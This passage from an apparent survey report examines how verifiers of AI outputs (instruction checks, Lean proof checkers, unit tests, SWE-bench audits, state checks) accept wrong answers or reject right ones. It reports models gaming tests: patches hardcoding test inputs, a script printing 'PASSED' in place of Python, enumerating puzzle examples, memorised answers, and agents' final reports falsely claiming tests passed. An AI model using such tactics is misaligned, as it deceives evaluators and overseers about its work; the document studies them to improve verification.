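The model then labels each constraint as checkable by code or requiring judgement. It writes Python functions to check the length and the two keywords, and a question for a model judge to check the topic and tone. NSVIF runs all of these on the text, and the Z3 solver combines the results according to the formula. Every constraint already has a verdict by the time Z3 runs, so the solving is easy.

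Su and colleagues tested NSVIF on 820 texts, of which 391 followed their instructions and 429 did not. The table gives the number of errors for NSVIF and several alternatives, all using GPT-4.1, and the J calculated from those numbers.

| Verifier | Wrong texts accepted (of 429) | Right texts rejected (of 391) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 347 | 2 | 0.19 |
| Model judge with an optimised prompt | 41 | 173 | 0.46 |
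| Model judge playing several roles that debate | 117 | 60 | 0.57 |
| NSVIF without code for individual constraints | 81 | 49 | 0.69 |
| Full NSVIF | 23 | 18 | 0.90 |

Much of this improvement comes from surface checks. The version without code still splits the instruction into constraints and uses Z3, but a model judges every constraint. Adding code raises J from 0.69 to 0.90, partly because code can count words, whereas GPT-4.1 tends to estimate. Eight of the ten constraint types in the test concern wording or structure, which a surface check can verify completely.

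None of the full system's 41 errors came from Z3. In all 23 false acceptances, GPT-4.1 changed the text while passing it to the checking code, and the changed version followed the instruction. Of the 18 false rejections, 12 came from the model's judgements of topic or tone. In four others, the model failed to write working code, and NSVIF fell back on a model judge, which was wrong. In the remaining two, the model added a constraint that wasn't in the instruction in one case and changed the text in the other. Using ordinary software to pass the original text to the checks should easily prevent the copying errors.

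Translation gets worse with weaker models. GPT-4o missed part of a rule about which lines to ignore when counting words, so it wrote incorrect code. GPT-4o-mini found all the constraints in 734 of the 820 instructions but miscategorized at least one in 508. For example, it treated a text's topic as something code could check, then wrote code that only searched for the word "education".

Su and colleagues report that with GPT-4o-mini, NSVIF had a lower F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) than a plain model judge, at 37.3% versus 66.6%. But F1 doesn't count correct rejections of wrong texts, and the judge accepted almost everything. J is about 0.18 for NSVIF and 0.12 for the judge, so neither was very useful.

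Translation is probably harder in practice than in this test. Su and colleagues built each instruction from a fixed set of constraints, so it always had a clear logical form. Real requests often leave conditions unstated or use words such as "brief" that have no exact translation.

### Missed solutions and invalid reasoning

A deductive check can be right about every statement it tests and still pass an incomplete answer. Yin describes a problem where the task is to find every value of a for which a function's maximum between 0 and 2 equals 3. The right answer is {0, 2}, but a model gave only a = 2. The verifier substituted 2 into the problem, confirmed that it worked and passed the answer. It did not test 0, because the model had not proposed it.

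The equation a² = 2a has two solutions, 0 and 2. If a model gives only a = 2, substituting it gives 4 = 4, so the answer passes even though it omits 0. A verifier could instead solve the equation with algebra software, which rewrites it as a(a − 2) = 0, finds the solution set {0, 2}, and compares this with the proposed set {2}. The sets differ, so the answer fails.

The two methods test different conditions. If C is the set of proposed answers and P is the property they should have, then

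- C is correct if every member of C has property P;
- C is complete if everything with property P is in C.

Substitution tests only whether the solutions given are correct, so even an empty answer would pass. When a task asks for all solutions, an answer is right if and only if it is both correct and complete. When a task asks for any one solution, substitution is enough.

Testing more values doesn't solve the problem if there are infinitely many to test. In one of Yin's experiments on 20 problems, the verifier wrongly passed three answers because its sample of values didn't include the one that would have exposed the error. Comparing solution sets avoids this, but only if software can find the whole set. Yin recommends stating in advance which problems a verifier covers, such as polynomial equations up to the fourth degree.

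A sound verifier can also check the wrong question. Yin's mathematics system had a language model split each problem into parts, solve them and send them to a verifier that had passed all 42 of its own test cases. The system solved 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems in three runs, while the same model alone solved all 20 every time. Yin attributes the results mainly to how the model split the problems, because the verifier could correctly confirm the answer to a part that did not belong to the original problem.

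A right answer can also come from invalid reasoning, and accepting it is a false acceptance if the task requires valid reasoning. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of logic puzzles in which a model sees labelled examples and has to find the rule behind them. Suppose a puzzle labels blocks 1, 4 and 7 "yes" because they are red. The intended answer is "red blocks", but "block 1, block 4 or block 7" produces the same labels. The checker tested only the labels, so it accepted both kinds of answer. On up to 74% of the hard puzzles, one model listed the examples instead of finding a rule.

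That rate is not typical, because it is the highest for any model in the study and the models had trained on this kind of reward. But it shows that a correct result can be weak evidence of sound reasoning. Listing the three blocks gives no reason to expect the next red block to be a "yes" too.

### What a proof checker guarantees

A proof checker tests the reasoning as well as the conclusion. In Lean, the most widely used language for this purpose in AI research, a proof is code attached to a formal statement. Lean expands the code into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against the rules of Lean's logic. If the kernel accepts the proof and has no bugs, the statement follows from the axioms. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement someone intended.

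Failure to find a proof is much weaker evidence. In *MathlibLemma (2026)*, experts proved 78% of a sample of formal statements that models had failed to prove. Most of the rest lacked a condition that mathematicians take for granted, such as that a set is not empty. A verifier that rejects every statement a model cannot prove would therefore reject many true ones.

Acceptance also depends on the software around the kernel. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that let the "apply?" command report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had checked. At least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that writes Lean proofs, depended on this bug. A file can also declare a statement as an axiom, which lets a model "prove" the statement by citing it.

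The kernel can have bugs too. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found several in Lean's kernel and in other proof checkers. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug unless told to. But a model can benefit from a bug without knowing about it if training rewards the proofs the checker accepts.

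The Lean manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain ordinary mistakes, from malicious ones, which may exploit the system. It counts AI-written proofs as malicious if nobody has reviewed them. It recommends checking these with a program called comparator, which allows only a conservative set of axioms and confirms that the proved theorem matches a separate copy of the intended statement.

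### Formal statements that miss the meaning

A small mistake can change a formal statement's meaning. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean still compiles the statement, because a statement doesn't have to be true to be well formed.

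This mistake causes a false rejection, since a model that can prove the real theorem cannot prove the false statement. It can't cause a false acceptance, because the kernel will not accept a proof of a false statement. A statement weaker than the real theorem does cause a false acceptance, because a model can prove it without solving the original problem.

The next table lists some faults from Ammanamanchi and colleagues' audit of Lean benchmarks. The equation in the first row is a simple illustration of one they describe.

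| Fault | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's arithmetic differs from ordinary arithmetic | For natural numbers, Lean gives 2 − 3 = 0, so a − b + b = a is false when a = 2 and b = 3 | No valid proof exists |
| Part of the problem is missing | The statement contains an inequality but not the question of when the two sides are equal | A proof of half the problem passes |
| The conditions contradict each other | A condition says that no number below N is a period of a sequence, but the definition always counts 0 as a period | Any conclusion follows |
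| The original problem is wrong | A formula for the solutions of an equation has two variables swapped | The formal version repeats the error |

The audit ran automatic checks on five benchmarks, including 13 released versions with about 10,300 problems in total. It produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 came with a proof of the fault, such as a counterexample or a demonstration that the conditions can never all hold. These figures don't give an error rate, because the same fault can appear in several overlapping versions and most findings are only warnings, for example that a formula might divide by zero. One release of ProverBench, with 325 problems, accounts for 208 of the 398 proven faults, nearly all of them statements assumed without proof in its files.

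Faults like these can raise or lower a model's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements with proven faults and gave both versions to two models. Neither model proved any of the original statements, but DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved three of the corrected ones and Kimina-Prover-8B proved two. On another benchmark, ProofNet, the original statements were often too weak, and models did worse on a corrected version. Faults that raise scores and faults that lower them can partly cancel out within a benchmark, so a plausible overall score is no evidence that the statements are right.

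A formal statement can also be accurate but differ from the paper's main result. In October 2026, OpenAI released 290 theorems with accompanying Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of them does not state the main theorem of the paper. For example, one paper claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with checked code could easily have assumed it did.

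*A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4 (2026)* lists 20 entries in its own code that prove less than the textbook theorems they are named after. In 11 of these, the textbook conclusion is part of a definition, and the kernel correctly accepts a "proof" that only restates it.

### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Checking a formal proof involves more than checking its steps, as the largest recent test of proof checking shows. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers, has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the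 statement and the proof were correct.

The certification applied four criteria that Xena had published the week before. Only the last concerns the validity of the steps.

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools found an exact match |
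| Is the proof valid? | Several independent checkers accepted it |

The statement was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it more than a year before the proof appeared, so nobody could have worded it to suit the proof. It is also short. In ordinary notation, it says that for every complex number s,

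if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1, and s ≠ −2(n + 1) for every natural number n, then the real part of s is 1/2

Natural numbers in Lean start at 0, so −2(n + 1) gives exactly −2, −4, −6 and so on. The condition s ≠ 1 is there because the zeta function is undefined at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Lean's version of zeta has a value there too.

The meaning of a formal statement depends on the definitions behind it. If a submission redefined the zeta function, its theorem could look like the Riemann hypothesis but mean something else. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, therefore confirmed that all 8,322 Mathlib files behind the proof were identical to the official copies. He also confirmed that the main theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. The communities' own comparison started from a separate file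 that contained the statement and imported only Mathlib.

To test the steps, they exported the proof as plain data so that no code hidden in the submission could interfere with the checkers. They then ran Lean's official kernel and several other checkers written in different programming languages. Two, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a proof of a false statement, provided standard set theory is consistent. This formal proof addresses both bugs in their code and possible flaws in Lean's logic.

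Some checkers failed to reach a verdict at first. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron could not process one type of definition in the proof. lean4lean accepted 175,182 of the 175,187 files but reached its step limit on the other five, which passed when Sutherland raised the limit. Counting these failures as rejections would have made a valid proof look doubtful, which is another reason to report coverage separately from errors.

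Using several proof checkers helps more than using several model judges. The judges in the previous section often accepted the same wrong answers, whereas a bug in one proof checker is unlikely to appear in another written independently. But every proof checker starts from the same formal statement, so adding more checkers does not help if that statement is wrong.

### Whether the formal statement is right

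The third premise of the argument for deeper checks was that the reference is right. For a proof checker, the reference is the formal statement. The Riemann hypothesis is close to a best case for getting that statement right, because it is a single famous claim that takes a couple of lines to state and uses definitions experts had already examined.

Other statements are much harder to check. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. According to Xena, the theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and nobody is known to have checked them all carefully. Xena considers the proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a mistake in the definitions would probably have made the theorem false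 and so impossible to prove. That argument is weaker for mistakes that make a statement easier to prove.

A system that checks many answers usually needs a language model to write a new formal statement for each one. Gupta and Joshi report a precision of 84.5% for one such system, which translates an answer into a formal statement and then tries to prove it. This means 15.5% of the answers it accepted were wrong. They do not say how many of these errors came from translation, but translation probably caused most of them, since the kernel seldom accepts an invalid proof.

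Asking a model to compare the formal statement with the original problem is again a semantic check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested this on 92 problems, asking about six kinds of fault in each. GPT-5.2, an older model, found 91% of the faults, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. The check is useful for deciding what an expert should read first, but it can't replace the expert.

Model-written conditions can still be accurate when the task is narrow. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (Zouak, Boukhalfa et al., 2026) removed one condition from each of thousands of theorems and asked models to find a counterexample to the altered statement. For example, "every prime number greater than 2 is odd" becomes "every prime number is odd", which is false, and the counterexample is 2. A verifier has to confirm that 2 meets the remaining condition (it is prime) and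 violates the conclusion (it is not odd).

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a separate Python verifier for each altered theorem. These programs use shortcuts that would not work for every input, so Zouak and colleagues audited their verdicts instead of their code. One author judged 177 proposed counterexamples from the test set and agreed with 99 of the verifiers' 101 acceptances and 74 of their 76 rejections, or 97.7% of all verdicts.

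Zouak and colleagues report a false-acceptance rate of 2.0%, but they divide by the number of accepted answers. Dividing by the number of wrong answers, as this report does elsewhere, gives 2.6%, and J is 0.95 for this sample. With so few errors, the true rate could be as high as about 9%, and only one person judged the cases. The task also suits this kind of check because a counterexample is a specific object that a short program can test. A theorem about every possible object can't be tested this way, so someone who understands both the mathematics and Lean still has to read the statement.

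## Executable checks: running code and inspecting the result

Executable checks run a model's output, or read the state that an agent left behind, and compare the result with an expected one. The output might be a function, a database query or a series of edits to a spreadsheet. Nobody has to translate a program into logic, as a formal proof would require, because the computer runs it as the model wrote it. But each run covers only one case, so a program that passes its tests can still be wrong on other inputs.

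### What a test suite covers

A unit test runs a small piece of a program on a chosen input and checks the result. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, and a model writes this function:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

| Input | Expected | Returned | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
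| [3, 1, 2] | 3 | 3 | Pass |
| [7] | 7 | 7 | Pass |
| [2, 9, 4] | 9 | 9 | Pass |
| [−3, −1] | −1 | 0 | Fail |

The function passes the first three tests but fails the fourth. Because "best" starts at 0, the function returns 0 whenever every number in the list is negative. The first three lists each contain a positive number, so testing more lists like them would not have revealed the mistake.

Random inputs help, but slowly. If a wrong program fails on a share p of inputs, the probability that n random tests all miss the mistake is

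(1 − p)^n

If a bug affects 1% of inputs, 100 random tests will miss it 37% of the time, and it takes 299 tests to reduce the chance of missing it to below 5%. People who write tests do better by choosing unusual inputs, such as empty lists and negative numbers, but they have to think of those inputs themselves.

Tests check a program more deeply than parsing or word overlap, because they can usually detect a plus sign changed to a minus, provided that some test runs that line. A suite that tested only what the task requires would never reject a correct program, but many suites test more than that, so they reject some correct programs as well as accepting some incorrect ones.

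### More tests for HumanEval

HumanEval has 164 Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each, according to *Enhancing LLM Code Generation* (2025). *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, which generates more test inputs by asking a language model for them and by altering existing ones. The resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, has 80 times more tests. Gupta and Joshi report that the added tests lowered measured pass rates, with the largest drop ranging from 19.3% to 28.9% depending on how many attempts a model had at each problem.

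The choice of inputs mattered more than the number of tests. Liu and colleagues also made a version of HumanEval+ that was 47 times smaller and about as effective at finding wrong programs.

Extra tests can also be wrong or too strict. In a study of MBPP, another set of short Python problems, 15.30% of one model's programs passed the original tests but failed an extended set. Only about half of the failing programs that the researchers inspected were wrong, according to Gupta and Joshi. A drop in the pass rate after adding tests therefore does not directly measure how many wrong programs the old tests accepted.

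### Wrong patches that pass on purpose

More recent evidence comes from SWE-bench, which uses larger tasks based on issues (reported problems) from open-source Python projects. An agent receives the issue and the project's code and writes a patch, a set of changes meant to fix the problem. Hidden tests then run on the patched project. Some fail on the original code and should pass after the fix. Others should pass both before and after, to check that the patch has not broken anything else. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 of these tasks that engineers selected to avoid unclear issues and unfair tests.

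Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how often a wrong patch can pass. Rajan gave a model the issue, the tests that the fix has to pass, and the start of the reference patch (the fix the project's developers adopted). The model then tried to write patches that passed the tests without solving the issue. Rajan ran each passing patch and the reference patch on further inputs to compare their behavior. The table gives the share of 49 tasks on which at least one passing patch behaved differently from the reference patch.

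| Attacking model | Differs on any input | Differs on an input that the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the reference patch | 32.0% | 10.2% |

One of these patches applies the required encryption settings only to the exact file names in the test. The middle column probably overstates the problem, because a patch can differ from the reference in ways that don't matter. The last column is stricter, since it counts only differences on inputs the issue mentions.

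Rajan's first version of the paper reported 28.6% for Claude Sonnet 4, and Gupta and Joshi cite nearly the same figure. Comparing the patches with the reference lowered Rajan's figure, because on three of the 14 tasks the only passing "wrong" patches were the correct fix. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 had no reference patch to avoid, 31% of its passing patches were the developers' own fix, perhaps because solving the problem is the easiest way to pass the tests when the fix is short.

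These figures count the tasks on which a wrong patch passed the tests. They are not false-acceptance rates, because the attacker had several attempts at each task, and they depend on the attacker as well as the tests. Of the 127 patches that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote, 25 passed, and 18 of those behaved differently from the reference. The 49 tasks come from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects.

### How many ordinary passes are wrong

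Agents trying to solve a task make different mistakes than attackers do. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 4,487 runs in which agents passed the tests of five coding benchmarks. For each run, a model listed the requirements in the task's instructions, looked for any that the patch might violate, and wrote tests for them. A test counted only if the reference solution passed it and the agent's patch failed it. A second model then confirmed that the instructions required the tested behaviour.

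One task involves saving compressed snapshots of a program, and the official test checks that one compressed file is shorter than another. An agent passed by cutting bytes off the end of the file, which corrupted it. The audit's test decompresses the file, so the corrupted file would fail.

Overall, the audit rejected 34.4% of the passes. The table gives the results for each benchmark. The last column is an estimate of the false-acceptance rate, which is the number of rejected passes divided by the number of wrong runs. The estimate assumes that every run that failed the official tests was wrong.

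| Benchmark | Runs | Passed | Passes the audit rejected | Share of passes | False-acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1,000 | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 24% |
| SkillsBench | 85 | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 1,462 | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 6,236 | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 27% |
| SWE-Marathon | 79 | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 23% |

The tests in SWE-bench Verified and DeepSWE accept wrong runs at almost the same estimated rate, about one in four. A much smaller share of SWE-bench Verified's passes are wrong, mainly because the agent solved most of its tasks, which left few wrong patches for the tests to accept. SWE-bench Verified's true false-acceptance rate may be higher than the estimated 24%, because its tests also reject many correct patches, and the estimate counts those as wrong.

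The result also depends on which extra tests the auditor uses. Across DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon, the full TestJack audit rejected 43.2% of passes. SWE-ABS, an older method that writes its extra tests without using any agent's patch, rejected 8.5%. A cheaper version of TestJack, which reuses tests written for a few patches on all the others, rejected 63.6%, but the full audit rejected only half of those same passes.

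Rajan's audit of DeepSWE gives a much lower figure. Of 1,344 passing patches from five leading models, only 12 (0.9%) were confirmed as wrong after three rounds of review by language models. Before those reviews, however, 542 patches (40%) had behaved differently from the reference on something the instructions required, which is close to the 43.5% that Yao and colleagues rejected. The two audits cover different runs, but they seem to disagree more about which differences make a patch wrong than about how the patches behave. Rajan describes the 12 as a lower bound, and the true rate probably lies between the two results.

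### Right patches that fail

Tests can also reject patches that solve the problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or issue description for 59.4% of the tasks.

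In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests require a particular way of writing the fix. One test file imports a function called get_annotation that isn't named in the issue, so the tests crash on a patch that solves the problem under any other name. In another 18.8%, the tests cover behaviour that isn't described in the issue. For example, one task's tests cover three problems that developers fixed together in one mathematical function, but the agent is given a description of only one.

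These rates apply to tasks that o3 found hard, so they overstate the problem for the whole benchmark. Even so, 59.4% of the 138 tasks is 82, or 16.4% of all 500. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), Claude Fable 5 scores 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified, so it fails about 25 tasks and must pass at least 57 of the 82 faulty ones.

OpenAI found evidence that models had memorized the answers, though some of those passes may be lucky guesses. Every leading model it tested could reproduce details of some tasks or their reference patches. On one task, the tests required a parameter that the issue did not clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning drew on memorized release notes showing that a later version of the project had added it. A model can pass a faulty test this way that an equally capable programmer who had never seen the project would fail.

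OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, and Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) agree in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that the benchmark can no longer measure the best models. OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks and adds written requirements to each issue. It then audited that benchmark too, and in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation.

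Dan and colleagues revised SWE-bench Pro to fix such problems. They repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks, in a review on which 23 engineers spent 404 hours. When an engineer changed a task's instructions, a second engineer who had not seen the reference patch had to solve the task from the new instructions alone. The table lists the main fault in each of the 480 tasks.

| Fault | Repaired | Removed | Usual effect |
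|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty grading software or environment | 228 | 19 | Rejects right patches |
| Tests require something the instructions omit | 119 | 22 | Rejects right patches |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | Rejects right patches |
| Tests miss part of the change | 1 | 33 | Accepts wrong patches |
| Instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 | Makes the task easier |
| Other | 15 | 6 | Varies |

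Faults that make correct patches fail account for 403 of the 480. These faults are easier to notice than missing tests, because they produce visible failures to investigate, whereas few people question a pass. The count therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the usual view that tests err mainly by accepting wrong programs. The revised benchmark still has many missing tests. When Rajan attacked 100 of its tasks, wrong patches passed on 23. One of these patches was supposed to rewrite database queries but instead contained a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

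The most common fault was in the grading programs rather than the choice of tests. Some ran out of memory, and others misread the test results. The original system also ran the tests on the same virtual machine that the agent had used. Dan and colleagues showed that an agent could receive full marks without changing any project code, by replacing the Python program with a script that prints "PASSED". A passing result is therefore reliable evidence that the program ran only if the evaluator controls the machine. The new version applies the patch to a clean copy of the project before running the tests.

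### Whether maintainers would accept the patch

A patch can do everything the issue asks and still be unacceptable to the project's maintainers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 patches by AI agents. According to *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency among human reviewers.

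To make that adjustment, METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers did not know who had written each patch and accepted only 68% of the human ones. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. Without this step, the gap between the test pass rate and the maintainers' acceptance rate would look larger than it is.

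The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches: the patch did not fix the issue, it broke other code, or its code was poor. If the specification is that the project should work, only patches rejected for the first two reasons are clearly false acceptances. Poor code matters to a maintainer because people will have to read and change it later, but no test of the program's behaviour can detect it.

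The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the result may not hold for current agents. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after review. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches.

The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. OpenAI's much higher rate of faulty tasks doesn't contradict this, because OpenAI looked only at tasks that a strong model kept failing, and unfair tests are bound to be more common among those.

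### Comparing the results of database queries

The same gap between tested and untested cases appears when a model writes queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. A common check runs the model's query and a reference query on the same database and accepts if the results match. Suppose the question is who earns more than 50,000, and the "staff" table has two rows:

| name | salary |
|---|---|
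| Ana | 70,000 |
| Ben | 40,000 |

Two different queries return the same answer:

| Query | Result | Result after adding Carla, who earns 60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| SELECT name FROM staff WHERE salary > 50000 | Ana | Ana, Carla |
| SELECT name FROM staff WHERE salary = (SELECT MAX(salary) FROM staff) | Ana | Ana |

The second query finds whoever earns the most, which is a different question. It passes on the two-row table only because the highest earner happens to be the only person above 50,000. Adding Carla makes the two queries return different results, just as the list of negative numbers exposed the faulty function.

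Two queries are equivalent if they return the same result on every possible database, so a match on one database is necessary but not sufficient for equivalence. Queries that aren't equivalent are most likely to match by coincidence when the expected result is short. If the right answer is 0 or an empty table, many unrelated queries will match it. Running both queries on several databases with different contents makes a coincidental match less likely.

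Comparing results can also reject correct queries. If the question doesn't mention order, a query that returns Carla before Ana is as good as one that returns Ana first, but a strict comparison treats them as different. The checker's author has to decide whether row order, duplicate rows and extra columns matter, and the right decision depends on the question.

The reference query can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that found annotation errors in 62% of a sample of text-to-SQL tasks, in which a model turns a question into a query. Not every error changes the query's result, but when one does, the check compares the model's result with a wrong answer.

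### Reading the state an agent leaves behind

An agent that operates software changes files, settings and records, and a check can read these directly. In the earlier example of a 30-minute meeting with Leo, a program could read the length of the calendar entry and detect the three-hour booking. The result wouldn't depend on how the agent made the booking or what it told the user.

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides executable checks for 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, with about seven checks per task. Depending on the application, the code reads the state through a browser's debugging tools, a program's settings database or the saved file.

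On 120 completed tasks that people had also marked, these checks matched the human verdict on 113, and a model judge matched it on 95. The judge worked from the agent's actions and screenshots, where serious mistakes can be almost invisible. If an agent types two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, the screen looks nearly the same, but code that reads the cells finds the error.

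The checks became this accurate only after repairs. On the same 120 tasks, an earlier version matched human judgments about 85% of the time, not far above the judge's 79%. To find the faults, Wei and colleagues ran an agent on 450 simple tasks and compared the code's verdicts with those of a language model. The two disagreed on 159 tasks. The code was wrong on 76 of these, and an automatic procedure fixed it for 68. A model judge can therefore help find errors in a more accurate check.

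The comparison also left out tasks that suit a judge better. Wei and colleagues excluded 17 tasks from the benchmark because code could not check every requirement. For instance, code might confirm from a file that a diagram contains two boxes and an arrow, but not that the arrow visibly connects them.

*DocOps* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to checking edits to Excel, Word, PowerPoint and PDF files. In one spreadsheet task, the agent has to calculate the total maintenance cost, which is 9,125. Typing 9125 into the cell would look correct on screen, but the number would not update if a cost changed. The check therefore opens the file, requires a formula in the cell and recalculates the total from the underlying data.

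Part of that check is still a surface check. To confirm that the formula is suitable, the published code searches it for "sumif" or "sumproduct", the names of two Excel functions. A formula that adds up a filtered list could give the same total and update correctly but would fail because it contains neither name.

Jiang and colleagues tested their checks in two ways. A reviewer examined 128 verdicts and agreed with 122, or 95.3%. The other six were evenly divided between false acceptances and false rejections. They also introduced five kinds of fault into each of 36 correct files:

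| Fault | Detected |
|---|---|
| Wrong content | 35 of 36 |
| Damaged document structure | 33 of 36 |
| Change to something the agent should have left alone | 34 of 36 |
| Missing file | 36 of 36 |
| Unreadable file | 36 of 36 |

The checks detected 174 of 180 faults (96.7%), but this total includes missing and unreadable files, which any check that opens the file will detect. For the other three kinds of fault, the checks detected 102 of 108 (94.4%). At least one of the misses was arguably not an error, because the fault changed only a display setting unrelated to the task. The human review is also limited, because only one person judged each verdict.

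### What the final state leaves out

A state check covers only the parts of the state that its author chose to read. If a task is to correct one cell, a check that reads only that cell will accept a file in which the agent has also deleted another worksheet. Jiang and colleagues therefore added checks for unwanted changes, but someone still has to list what should stay the same. Comparing everything with the original file would catch more damage, but it would also reject harmless changes, such as a new modification date.

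Checks that read the state can also be shallow. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) lists the checks available in its benchmark for coding agents. One confirms that the agent modified certain files. It can catch an agent that worked in the wrong place, but it accepts any change to the right file, including one that breaks the program. Another measures how much of the code a project's tests run. A test can run a line without checking its result, so high coverage does not guarantee that the tests would catch a mistake.

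The final state also shows little about how the agent reached it. An agent might read private files it did not need, or ignore an instruction to ask before deleting something, and still leave the state that the check expects. Podivilov and colleagues therefore also have language models review the full record of each session. In one set of reviews, the models found final reports that claimed all tests had passed although the record showed failures. A check of the files alone would miss these false claims. The reviews have the usual weaknesses of model judges, and Podivilov and colleagues have not yet formally measured how well the reviews agree with people's judgments.

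### Who wrote the tests

An executable check is reliable only if its tests and their expected results are right. OpenAI notes that developers write a project's tests to confirm one specific change. They know what their fix looks like, so they can safely test a function by a name that nobody else would guess. They also have little reason to test for mistakes they did not make. When a benchmark applies the same tests to other people's patches, the tests can therefore be too strict about details and too lenient about behaviour.

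Writing tests specifically for a benchmark removes some of these problems, but not the omissions. DeepSWE uses tests written from scratch to avoid the weaknesses of inherited ones, yet Yao and colleagues still rejected 43.5% of the passes. One of its tasks is to let programmers replace every second item of a list, or its items in reverse order, in a single step. The tests always take the new values from a separate list. An agent's solution passed them but failed when the new values came from the list being changed, because it overwrote items that it still had to copy.

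Language models can write more tests than people have time to write, but many of these tests are faulty. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to reject the wrong patches identified in the study. Of the 105 tests that ran and gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference patch. The causes included a wrong import path and an expected result opposite to the documented behaviour. Adding these tests to a benchmark without checking them would have replaced false acceptances with false rejections.

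Running each new test on the reference patch exposes such faults, but a useful test must also fail on the wrong patch. Rajan asked a model judge whether the new tests would block the patches they targeted. Running the tests settled 61 of the judge's "yes" answers and confirmed 31 of them. Of the other 30 tests, 14 failed on the reference patch and 16 blocked nothing because they passed on both patches. In one run, the judge reported that the new tests had repaired seven of eight tasks, but running them confirmed only one repair.

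Requiring that the reference pass a test and the wrong patch fail it works much better. In a later, larger audit of a set of training data, Rajan found 324 wrong patches that had passed their tests. A model wrote a test that met both requirements for 290 of them.

If the reference solution is wrong, this procedure discards tests that expect the right result and keeps tests that expect the wrong one. Even short reference programs can contain mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval were wrong.

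## Which checks remain when a set is selected to predict correctness

A developer can generate many candidate checks of different kinds, run them on outputs already labelled right or wrong, and keep the set whose verdicts best match the labels. If deeper checks track correctness better, they should tend to be selected. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka ran such an experiment with AutoPyVerifier. The selected sets had more checks of consistency and meaning than the starting sets, but they also had more checks of format. The experiment's scores and printed code make it weaker evidence about the value of deeper checks than it first appears.

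### How the search works

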